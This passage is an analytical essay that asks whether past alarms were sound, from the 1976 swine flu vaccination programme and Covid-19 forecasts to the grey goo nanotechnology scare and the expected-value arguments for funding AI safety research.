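In November a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and causes paralysis. More reports followed, and officials suspended the programme on 16 December. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reports 1,098 cases from October to January. Nearly half of these patients (532) had recently received the vaccine, compared with about a fifth of the population. Early estimates put the vaccine's risk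 at about 1 in 105,000 for the syndrome and 1 in 2 million for death, which implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million vaccinated people.

### Was vaccination worth the risk?

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) published an economic analysis the day before injections began. They estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion without preventive steps, and they used a 10% probability that one would come. On their figures, vaccinating adults aged 25 and over was worthwhile if more than 59% of them accepted.

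The cost rule shows why the committee's unspoken disagreement mattered. If vaccinating everyone would have prevented half of a $6 billion loss, the $135 million programme was worthwhile at any chance of an epidemic above 4.5%. Members who privately put the chance at 2% and those who put it at 20% should therefore have reached opposite conclusions. With only a fifth of the population vaccinated, the break-even probability was about 22%, though more people would have come forward for vaccination if swine flu had appeared. A repeat of 1918 would have cost far more than $6 billion and justified action at much lower odds.

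Most of the money was spent making the vaccine, so storing it would have saved little money. Waiting would mainly have spared people an unnecessary injection. If the chance of a pandemic was 10%, vaccinating early had a 90% chance of causing about 20 deaths with no benefit. It would still have saved lives on average if waiting would have led to more than about 180 extra deaths in a pandemic. The 1957 and 1968 pandemics each killed tens of thousands of Americans, so on deaths alone Sencer's choice looks better than its reputation suggests.

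If a pandemic virus had a 90% chance of causing a visible outbreak somewhere by October, seeing none should have cut the estimated chance of a pandemic from 10% to about 1%. Waiting would then have had to cause about 1,800 deaths, ten times as many as before, to justify injecting at once. Nobody knew about the side effect in October, but Russell Alexander had argued in March that doctors should not put foreign material into 200 million bodies without good evidence of need. Officials had no agreed trigger, so they had no occasion to ask whether the need had shrunk.

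Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, agree that the decision to begin immunization deserves serious debate, but conclude that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. Neustadt and Fineberg had already argued that false alarms also do harm, because people may not believe the next warning from a health agency that has lost credibility.

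### What people said in early 2020

By 27 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 2,798 cases of a new coronavirus, nearly all of them in China. The evidence of danger was already much stronger than it ever was in 1976, because the virus was clearly spreading and killing people. The table lists some of the main warnings and forecasts.

| Date in 2020 | Source | Warning or forecast |
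|---|---|---|
| 24–26 January | Poll of Americans | 37% very concerned about spread in the United States |
| 2 February | *New York Times* | Many leading experts think a pandemic likely |
| 6 February | Kelsey Piper, *Vox* | A "nightmare pandemic" is unlikely but possible |
| 20 February | Superforecasters | 3% chance of more than 200,000 reported cases within a month |
| 25 February | CDC | Spread in the United States is a question of when, not if |
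| 28 February | LessWrong, a rationalist forum | Most prominent early post urging readers to prepare |
| 11 March | WHO | Describes the outbreak as a pandemic |

Other coverage was dismissive. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) collects examples. *Vox* asked in a tweet whether this would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No", and the *New York Times* ran a piece headed "The pandemic panic". The table also lists warnings from both outlets, so critics and defenders of the press can cite the same publications.

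Some specialists warned bluntly of a pandemic. In mid-February a Harvard epidemiologist called one likely and said it would probably infect 40% to 70% of the world's people within a year if it came, according to Daily Kos' *There are officially 67,000 cases of COVID-19*. Investors were calmer, and US shares stood at a record high on 12 February.

### The superforecasters' 3%

The forecast of 20 February concerned how many cases WHO would report by 20 March. WHO had then counted about 75,000, so to pass 200,000 the total had to grow to more than 2.5 times that number in a month. It passed 200,000 on 19 March, according to Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020). Good Judgment is the company that grew out of the superforecasters' tournaments.

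One miss does not show that the superforecasters reasoned badly, but someone who had given the same outcome a 20% chance would gain credibility relative to them by a factor of almost seven.

Their slowness to revise is more damaging. The Winton Centre's *New blog*, a notice from a Cambridge risk-communication group, reports that two weeks later they had seen no reason to change their minds. According to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), the probability they gave to a total between 100,000 and 200,000 peaked at 96% in early March. On 13 March, with a week to go, they still gave a higher total only a 13% chance. The count then stood at 125,288 and had risen by about 5,000 one day and 7,000 the next. An average rise of about 10,700 a day would take it past 200,000 by 19 March. The 13% estimate was much too low, because the epidemic was accelerating in countries that were also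 expanding their testing.

The question writers made the same mistake. On 21 February, Good Judgment's public site posted a question about how many deaths WHO would report by 1 June, and the highest answer available was "More than 5,500". Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) shows that the count passed that figure by 15 March.

These numbers were forecasts of reported cases, not of whether there would be a pandemic. Reported cases depend on how many people get tested, so someone could have thought a pandemic quite likely and still expected WHO's count to stay below 200,000 until late March. People who cite the 3% as proof that the best forecasters dismissed the danger are reading too much into it.

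Specialists also had trouble predicting the number of deaths. McAndrew and Reich (2020) surveyed experts in infectious disease modelling, who predicted in March and April that the United States would have 150,000 to 250,000 deaths by the end of the year. The toll was about 350,000, higher than they predicted but well below the nearly one million they had considered plausible. Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the original tournaments, thought the experts were "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger" but perhaps less able to adapt as the crisis developed, according to Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19*.

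### Scott Alexander's argument

*A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* is by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog was popular with rationalists, a loose community of people who try to reason better, often by using explicit probabilities. He accepts that almost nobody could have predicted the scale of the pandemic in mid-February, but argues that journalists and officials decided badly because they heard that a disaster probably would not happen and acted as if it certainly would not. He thinks even a 10% chance deserved an alarming headline and serious preparation.

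He illustrates the difference with a survey about cryonics, the practice of freezing dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Frequent users of a rationalist forum, many of whom had paid for cryonics, estimated a 12% chance that it would work. A comparison group with no interest in cryonics estimated 15%. Their estimates were close, but the groups disagreed about what was worth doing about a small chance.

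Scott Alexander treats Piper's article of 6 February as a model of good judgement. Her prediction that Covid-19 "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic" was wrong, but she told institutions to prepare for the worst case and soon afterwards told readers to buy essential supplies. Alexander also praises the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who urged people to prepare in February 2020. In 2014 Tufekci had raised a similar alarm about Ebola, quoting a CDC projection of a million cases within months, but about 30,000 people caught it. Alexander does not count this against her, because she had said only that the worst might happen, and because such warnings may have helped to contain the outbreak.

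That defence is partly fair, but it could be used to excuse any number of false alarms. Ford could have used it too, since he said he would rather "gamble on the side of caution". The cost rule is a better way to tell good alarms from bad ones.

### What a 10% chance would justify

Masks are a good test case because they are cheap and Scott Alexander discusses them at length. The CDC had for years advised healthy people not to wear them in epidemics. Alexander thinks it did so because doctors treat measures that lack good trials as if they don't work. He put the chance that masks work at roughly 80%.

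Suppose that in January 2020 a government could order a billion masks for 50 cents each, or $500 million. A severe pandemic would kill 200,000 of its people, and officials value each life saved at $10 million, so the loss would be $2 trillion. There is an 80% chance that masks work, in which case this stock would prevent 1.25% of the deaths. The expected reduction in a severe pandemic is therefore 1%, worth $20 billion. The masks are worth buying if the chance of a severe pandemic is above 2.5%.

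Now suppose that an early national shutdown would cost $200 billion and prevent 20% of the deaths.

| Chance of a severe pandemic | Expected saving from masks (cost $0.5 billion) | Expected saving from a shutdown (cost $200 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.6 billion | $12 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion | $40 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion | $200 billion |

At 10%, the masks are well worth buying, but the shutdown is not worth its cost. Scott Alexander writes that a 10% or 20% chance of averting catastrophe would also have justified quarantine and social distancing. In this example, such a chance justifies a shutdown only if the pandemic would be much worse. At 10%, the shutdown breaks even if the pandemic would kill a million people. His argument is therefore very strong for cheap preparation and much less certain for measures that stop ordinary life.

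The mask calculation also assumes that the order leads factories to make more masks. Shops in several North American cities had sold out by the end of January, and a person who bought the last box left someone else without one. Unused masks, unlike injections, would have kept some value if no pandemic had come.

### Were the rationalists early?

Rationalists and effective altruists, who try to use evidence to find the best ways of helping others, have often cited Covid-19 as a success for their way of thinking. *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the user Yarrow, calls this a myth. The first LessWrong post about the virus was cautious and recommended vitamins. Real alarm appeared only in the last days of February. The most prominent warning, on 28 February, came three days after one from the CDC and two days after Canada's health minister advised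 people to stockpile food and medicine.

Yarrow's case is good but incomplete, because counting posts on one forum misses what people did privately or published elsewhere. Piper, whom Scott Alexander knew from a rationalist forum, wrote her article 19 days before the CDC's warning, though four days after the *New York Times* had reported the experts' fears. The LessWrong post also appeared two weeks before the US declared a national emergency. If infections double every three and a half days, they grow sixteenfold in two weeks, so readers who acted on the post gained something.

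Scott Alexander repeats a list of eight people who he says got things "exactly right", including Bill Gates and the investor Balaji Srinivasan. Three of them, Robin Hanson, Sarah Constantin and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have close ties to the rationalists. He gives no dates or probabilities for any of the eight, so readers can't score them from his account. He graded himself B-minus. He had begun half-hearted preparations in mid-February and, in early March, advised his readers to prepare.

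A large community will nearly always contain someone who was right. If each of 1,000 members has a 1% chance of raising the alarm about any given outbreak, about ten will do so each time, but people will remember them only if the outbreak becomes a pandemic. A fair test would count every disease alarm that members raised and compare their record with that of a similar group of educated people. Yarrow's audit covers only Covid-19, and Tufekci's Ebola warning is the only earlier alarm that Scott Alexander examines. Specialists have made bigger errors. Some forecast up to 200 million deaths from H5N1 bird flu, which had killed 455 people by 2020.

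The communities also had some influence. Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, later credited rationalists with persuading him that Britain had to change its policy. Yarrow doubts his account and points out that more than 200 scientists were publicly demanding tougher measures by 14 March, nine days before the national lockdown. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, paid Good Judgment to publish forecasts of the pandemic. Rationalists built microCOVID, a useful calculator that estimated the risk of everyday activities, but they released it to the public in August 2020, months after similar tools.

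In April 2020, Gregory Lewis, an effective altruist with a medical background who studies biological risks, said that many effective altruists he knew had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" in seeing the threat of Covid-19. But he also complained that they confidently repeated half-learned epidemiology, and that those who attacked Britain's early strategy were "right in the way that stopped clocks are right".

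Members were slower to revise their views when the news improved. *How we failed*, a retrospective on the same forum, defends early precautions such as quarantining parcels as reasonable at the time, but says the community was slow to relax as estimates of the danger got better. It reports anecdotally that some members avoided fairly safe outdoor activities even after full vaccination. However, Scott Alexander and two LessWrong users made predictions on the same questions in April 2020, and he later published how all three had done in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Few newspapers or health agencies did anything similar.

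One commenter on Yarrow's post notes that people sometimes use these success stories to support the community's warnings about AI. Covid-19 supports those warnings only modestly. Specialists had already described the danger, and some members of the community took it seriously sooner than most officials did.

In 1976, the advisers' private estimates were reasonable, but officials exaggerated them in public and committed to injections without deciding what would change their minds. The programme therefore fails the third test, and only the decision to make the vaccine clearly passes the second. In 2020, many officials and journalists fail the second test because they neglected cheap preparations, while the rationalists and effective altruists do somewhat better on the first two tests than on the third.

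## Self-replicating nanomachines

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines that would copy themselves. Like flu viruses, a handful could multiply into an enormous number, and Drexler warned that they might one day consume all life on Earth. Enthusiasts for his ideas called this outcome "grey goo". Nobody could build such a machine in 1986 and nobody can now, so the debate was about a technology that existed only as a design.

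Drexler called the technology nanotechnology, after the nanometre (a billionth of a metre). He meant building things with atomic precision, but scientists later used the word more broadly, including for powders made of very small particles.

### The assembler and the doubling arithmetic

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's description of a molecular assembler, a factory smaller than a living cell. It is a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a tape, conveyors bring in small groups of atoms, and the arm puts each group in place, where it bonds. With the right tape and some extra machinery, the assembler could build a copy of itself.

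Drexler assumed that a complete replicator, including a simple computer, would contain a billion atoms and place a million atoms per second. One copy would then take 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium needs under good conditions. A machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, the number of machines would double every 1,000 seconds and reach 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion, in the same time. The table continues the calculation for machines made of carbon.

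| Time | Doublings | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | 1.5 tonnes |
| 29 hours | 105 | More than the carbon in all living things |
| 38 hours | 138 | More than the Earth |

The arithmetic is correct, but it would also apply to bacteria, which could outweigh the Earth in about two days if they never ran out of food. Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals and would stop copying itself when they ran out. To threaten life on Earth, it would have to find its own energy and turn wood, soil or flesh into usable parts. Drexler imagined "tough, omnivorous" artificial bacteria that could do this and would spread like pollen. He argued reasonably that engineers can use materials and designs that evolution never reached, as they did with jet aircraft. But he had no design for a machine that could eat everything, and the doubling calculation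 is not evidence that one is possible.

### From guidelines to a call to stop

Drexler had cofounded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies. In February 1999 he and about a dozen others spent a weekend in Monterey, California, working on safety rules, which the institute published as guidelines. The June 2000 draft ruled out artificial replicators that could copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Freitas and Merkle, who both helped with the drafting, compare the guidelines loosely to the NIH rules for recombinant DNA. But unlike the biologists of 1975, who had experiments waiting, the nanotechnologists had no replicators to contain, so the guidelines required them to give up almost nothing and didn't restrain anyone.

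The scenario reached a far larger audience in April 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) had admired Drexler's book in the 1980s, but physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In 1999 a physicist friend told him that electronic components made from single molecules were now practical. Joy went back to the book and concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". This inference was weak, because a molecule that works as a switch is far simpler than a machine that builds copies of itself.

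Joy's larger argument also covered genetic engineering and intelligent robots. All three technologies could produce things that copy themselves, and he thought small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities. He rejected Drexler's proposed defence, a sort of immune system for the biosphere, because it might attack the biosphere itself. The only realistic choice he saw was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

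Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to the 1972 treaty banning them. The precedent is less encouraging than he suggested, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme. Joy admitted that verification would be even harder for technologies with large commercial markets. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the advances were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the better answer.

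### The argument about chemistry

Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought assemblers were physically impossible. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that because a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, an assembler would need several "fingers" to control them. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around the reaction and too sticky to let go of what they held.

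Drexler answered in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three further letters and an introduction by Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position, and the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours as in any reaction. Enzymes and ribosomes, which build molecules in cells, also work without fingers.

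Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, so they cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials of modern technology. A replicator that depended on water would have many of the weaknesses of living things, and one that worked without it would need an unknown kind of chemistry.

Drexler responded that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and keeping other molecules apart would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong product, because the atoms have to move along a particular path in many dimensions. He expected the list of reactions that would work reliably to be "very, very short".

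Drexler and Smalley never agreed, and their supporters drew different conclusions. The Foresight Institute stressed Smalley's concession that an assembler with enzyme-like tools could do precise chemistry, but he had conceded this only to argue that such a machine could build very little. The New Atlantis (2004) was too generous to Drexler in claiming that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him, since he had not shown a set of reactions that would build a replicator. Smalley wrongly took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea could not work.

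Drexler had asked for an independent review. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or versatile molecular manufacturing might become. That uncertainty was a good reason to doubt both Smalley's "impossible" and Joy's "quite likely".

### Drexler's revision

By then Drexler had publicly withdrawn the most frightening part of his scenario. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Drexler (2004) summarized its message in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, writing that non-replicating systems are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture.

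The 1986 assembler carried its own instructions and chemical processors. A desktop factory could instead take in prepared chemicals, follow instructions from an external computer, and join small parts into larger ones. It could make the parts for a second factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but no part of it could operate in a field or a forest. An accident would therefore be very unlikely to release grey goo, since someone would first have to design a free-living replicator that manufacturers did not need. Phoenix and Drexler thought deliberate misuse, such as making new weapons, was the more serious danger.

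The people who had spread the scenario deserve credit for correcting it. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* describes grey goo as "now considered unlikely, but still possible", which is a fair conclusion from the argument. But the correction came late, since Drexler's 1992 technical book had already described desktop factories. It also suited Drexler to calm a fear that was hurting his field. He still believed that molecular manufacturing would be so powerful that failing to develop it would amount to unilateral disarmament.

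### Nanoparticles and research money

Remarks by the Prince of Wales in 2003 led to banner headlines about grey goo, a member of the later British review recalled in Physics World. The prince wrote the next year that he had never used the phrase and did not believe in the scenario. Amid the controversy, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review nanotechnology. Many participants at a workshop for the review thought that self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Some were more concerned about nanoparticles and nanotubes, which might harm health in unpredictable ways.

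The working group took the same position in its final report of July 2004. It found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. It gave much more attention to nanoparticles, because a familiar substance can become more reactive and may reach different parts of the body when its particles are very small. It recommended that safety regulators treat such particles as new substances and that industry avoid releasing them until more was known.

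Grey goo certainly took up newspaper space that could have gone to nanoparticles, but the scare may also have helped get nanoparticles examined. The campaign group Corporate Watch (2004) wrote that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had wanted the review to "park" the controversy, but that it vindicated people who were worried about nanoparticles. Nobody can say how soon a similar review would have come without the headlines. Drexler also complained in 2004 that grey goo was a distraction, but from research paths and strategic competition rather than from nanoparticles.

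Smalley feared that talk of disaster would turn the public against nanotechnology. He had read the 30 best of several hundred school essays on the subject and found that nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Yet funding for mainstream research kept growing. Two days after their exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion over four years. The New Atlantis even suggested that politicians thought they were paying for Drexler's vision, while the field's commercial advocates had more modest products in mind, such as stain-resistant trousers.

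Drexler's research received very little funding. He blamed the belief that it could not work, and scientists who wanted public money also had a motive to distance themselves from him. Assemblers may have failed to appear partly because hardly anyone tried to build them, which makes their absence harder to interpret.

### Was only the date wrong?

The dates were clearly wrong. Joy's 20 years ended in 2020 without an assembler. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected the technology to be helping fight poverty and disease by the 2020s, and there is no sign of that either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, guessed in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He chose that date even though he had cited a trend that would reach the atomic scale in about 2035 and a date of 2013 that he attributed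 to Drexler.

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence against a warning. But these forecasters also predicted when the machine that would cause it would be built, and a confident prediction that fails is a strong reason to doubt the forecaster.

Early accounts also overstated the probability of an accident. Grey goo required assemblers to be possible, someone to build free-living ones, and those machines to outcompete natural life before anyone could stop them. If each of these had a 20% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 0.8%. Early accounts made the second step seem almost automatic, but Phoenix and Drexler showed that it was not. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, the physicist Richard Jones also called the grey goo scenario probably mistaken, though he thought ambitious nanotechnology might still succeed by another route. The chance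 that someone will eventually build a dangerous replicator on purpose remains unknown.

### From nanotechnology to AI

Fear of nanotechnology was one of the original reasons for trying to build advanced AI quickly. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 1999 message in which Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and wanted a superhuman AI to arrive first. The Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which he helped found in 2000, planned to build one itself, probably by 2008 or 2010. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom also argued for developing superintelligence early, partly because it would shorten the period in which people had dangerous replicators but no defence against them.

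The most troubling effect of the scare may be that a mistaken forecast about nanotechnology became an argument for hurrying AI, which Yudkowsky later regarded as almost certain to kill everyone. Other links between nanotechnology and AI safety are looser. *Timeline of AI safety* includes Joy's essay in the field's early history, and Drexler wrote a 2018 paper with Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord, who developed the formula for argument failure with a third researcher.

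In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argues that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other thoughtful people who have studied AI risk for a long time. He considers the nanotechnology forecast informative because Yudkowsky was very confident, both then and later about AI, that a new technology would soon bring doom. Yudkowsky has disavowed his work from before 2003, but as far as Garfinkel knew, he had not acknowledged this pattern of overconfidence. Garfinkel concedes that he deliberately picked bad predictions and that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made this one.

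The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that people who propose original ideas will always have mixed records, while cautious people look reliable because they seldom make bold predictions. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still take his ideas seriously. Another commenter answered that the exact probability affects decisions. Someone who thinks AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone has almost no reason to fund protection against pandemics, but someone who puts the risk at 50% still has good reason to. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about deference or defended it more explicitly.

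One wrong forecast can greatly reduce how much a reader should trust the next. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the events to which a forecaster gives 90% happen 90% of the time or only 10% of the time. After one such event fails to happen, the second possibility is nine times as likely as the first, and the reader should treat the forecaster's next 90% as about 18%. Most real cases would justify a smaller reduction, but even an 18% chance of human extinction would be an emergency.

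The reduction applies to the forecaster's estimate and to anyone who simply adopted it. It applies much less to people who never expected assemblers to arrive soon and who formed their views on AI by studying AI systems. Researchers can test those systems and measure their progress, which nobody could do with an assembler. The nanotechnology record is therefore a good reason to distrust confident dates and probabilities near 100% from people who made the earlier forecasts, but only a weak reason to dismiss the danger from AI.

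The grey goo warnings fail the first test on both the dates and the likelihood of an accident. The guidelines imposed a small enough burden to pass the second, but the argument for rushing AI was not a sound precaution. Drexler and his colleagues pass the third because they revised their own scenario, though only after it had frightened many people.

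## The expected-value argument for working on AI risk

Around 2000, a few people concluded that they should build AI quickly because they feared nanomachines. From about 2015, a much larger group of donors and researchers, many of them effective altruists, began moving money and careers into making AI safe. They relied on expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Many of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or higher, though critics often describe their reasoning as a bet on a tiny probability.

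### How much money moved

In January 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder close to effective altruism, made AI a major priority for 2016. Holden Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the problem was extremely important, few others were working on it, and progress seemed reasonably feasible. He also gave at least a 10% chance that AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution would arrive within 20 years.

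The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole AI safety field spent about $9 million in 2017. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) alone committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation. It also gave $10 million to Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately left mathematical research to work on AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation.

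Coefficient Giving still gives heavily to global health. Reid (2026) reports in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that its commitments to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell total $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028. A donor who simply maximised expected value would give everything to the cause that scored highest, so Coefficient Giving is evidently hedging.

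### The argument in steps

1. There is a real chance that AI will cause human extinction in the coming decades.
2. Extinction would kill everyone alive, more than eight billion people, and prevent all later generations.
3. Extra work on safety can reduce that chance by some amount.
4. The expected number of lives saved is the reduction multiplied by the number of lives at stake.
5. Per dollar or per career, this is more than the best alternative would save.

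Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that if mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

His 0.1% has to mean a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the number of lives saved would be a tenth as large, about 800,000. The figure is also a supposition about what a whole profession might achieve, and the argument depends mostly on such suppositions in its third step. A very high p(doom) might even make that step harder to believe, if the pessimism comes from the view that nothing seems likely to work.

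### Pascal's mugging

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky named a puzzle about expected value "Pascal's mugging." An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save an enormous number of people in return. You think there is one chance in a quadrillion that he can do it, so he promises to save ten quadrillion people. Giving him your wallet would then save ten lives in expectation, which is worth more than the wallet. If you lower your probability, he can promise to save more people. Almost everyone thinks paying him would be foolish, and some critics think donors to AI safety are making the same mistake.

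The usual reply is that the probability of an AI disaster is not tiny. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He grants that this principle could prohibit almost anything if someone claimed it might cause a big enough disaster, but he thinks this objection doesn't apply to AI because scientists' estimates of the risk are "very far from tiny".

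Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, shows that this reply is incomplete, because what matters is the probability that your own act averts the disaster. In his example, everyone knows that God will flip a coin to send all of humanity to heaven or to hell, and a stranger offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. Paying him is foolish even though the probability of hell is 50%, because your payment is very unlikely to change the result.

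Thornley believes this probability is high enough for AI because his readers are at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak support, because if each person in a chain of four introductions has a 1% chance of persuading the next, the chance of persuading the leader is one in 100 million.

Pointing to the high probability of disaster is a better reply when a government is deciding. A commenter on Thornley's post pointed out that people usually give this reply in debates about what society should do, and Thornley agreed that a government could plausibly avert a likely disaster. Another commenter argued that if 10,000 people together could substantially reduce the risk, it would be absurd for all of them to refuse because each one's share was small.

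### The numbers for a donor and a government

Suppose the field spends $10 billion over a decade and lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, with every dollar contributing equally. A donor who gives $10,000 pays for a millionth of the work and so has a one in 100 million chance of averting extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is 80 lives saved in expectation. GiveWell's best charities save a life for very roughly $5,000, so the same gift would save about two people from diseases such as malaria.

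| Reduction in risk from $10 billion | Chance that $10,000 averts extinction | Expected lives saved by $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| 0.1 points | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 0.01 points | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
| 0.001 points | 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 |

The AI donation has the higher expected value if the whole effort reduces the risk by more than 0.025 points. Nobody has measured the values in the first column, and reasonable people could choose any row. Even the top row is hardly a case of Pascal's mugging, though. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about one chance in 60 million of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and few people regard voting as a case of Pascal's mugging.

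Work on AI risk could also increase the risk. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, partly to gain influence over its approach to safety, and OpenAI went on to lead the race to build more powerful systems. If a project has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is only 0.01 points, which reduces Gowers's figure of eight million lives to 800,000.

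The case for government spending needs much less optimism. US agencies value a life saved at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person. For 340 million Americans, this comes to $34 trillion. A $10 billion programme would be worth its cost if it removed more than about 0.03% of that risk.

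Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, then asks how much a country should spend each year. In his model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal

effectiveness of spending × extinction risk × value of remaining life.

Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value for effectiveness, meaning that 1% more spending reduces the risk by 0.01% of its current level. With a 1% risk, and remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, optimal spending is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of GDP, which would be about $500 billion a year for the United States. His central case gives 15.8% of GDP, but it assumes that half the risk is removable and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that part. Where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, optimal spending in his model is zero. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic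 to fight a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

None of these calculations counts future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should leave them out. An argument that counts every possible future person "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending than governments undertake. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. But Ord's estimates are judgements, and the one for AI is the largest and the hardest to check.

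### The optimizer's curse

A donor who compares many causes and picks the one with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If ten projects are equally good and each estimate contains a random error, the project with the most favorable error will have the highest estimate. If the errors are normally distributed, that estimate will on average be too high by about one and a half standard deviations.

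The remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior, meaning what one would have expected before seeing the estimate. The noisier the estimate, the further it should move. If both the prior and the error follow a bell curve,

revised estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean,

where w = σ² / (σ² + τ²), σ is the spread of true values among projects of this kind, and τ is the typical error of the estimate.

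Suppose that projects save 10 lives per million dollars on average, with a spread of 10. A careful trial suggests that one project saves 20, give or take 5, and a rough calculation suggests that another saves 1,000, give or take 1,000.

| Project | Estimate | Weight w | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful trial | 20 lives | 0.8 | 18 lives |
| Rough calculation | 1,000 lives | 0.0001 | 10.1 lives |

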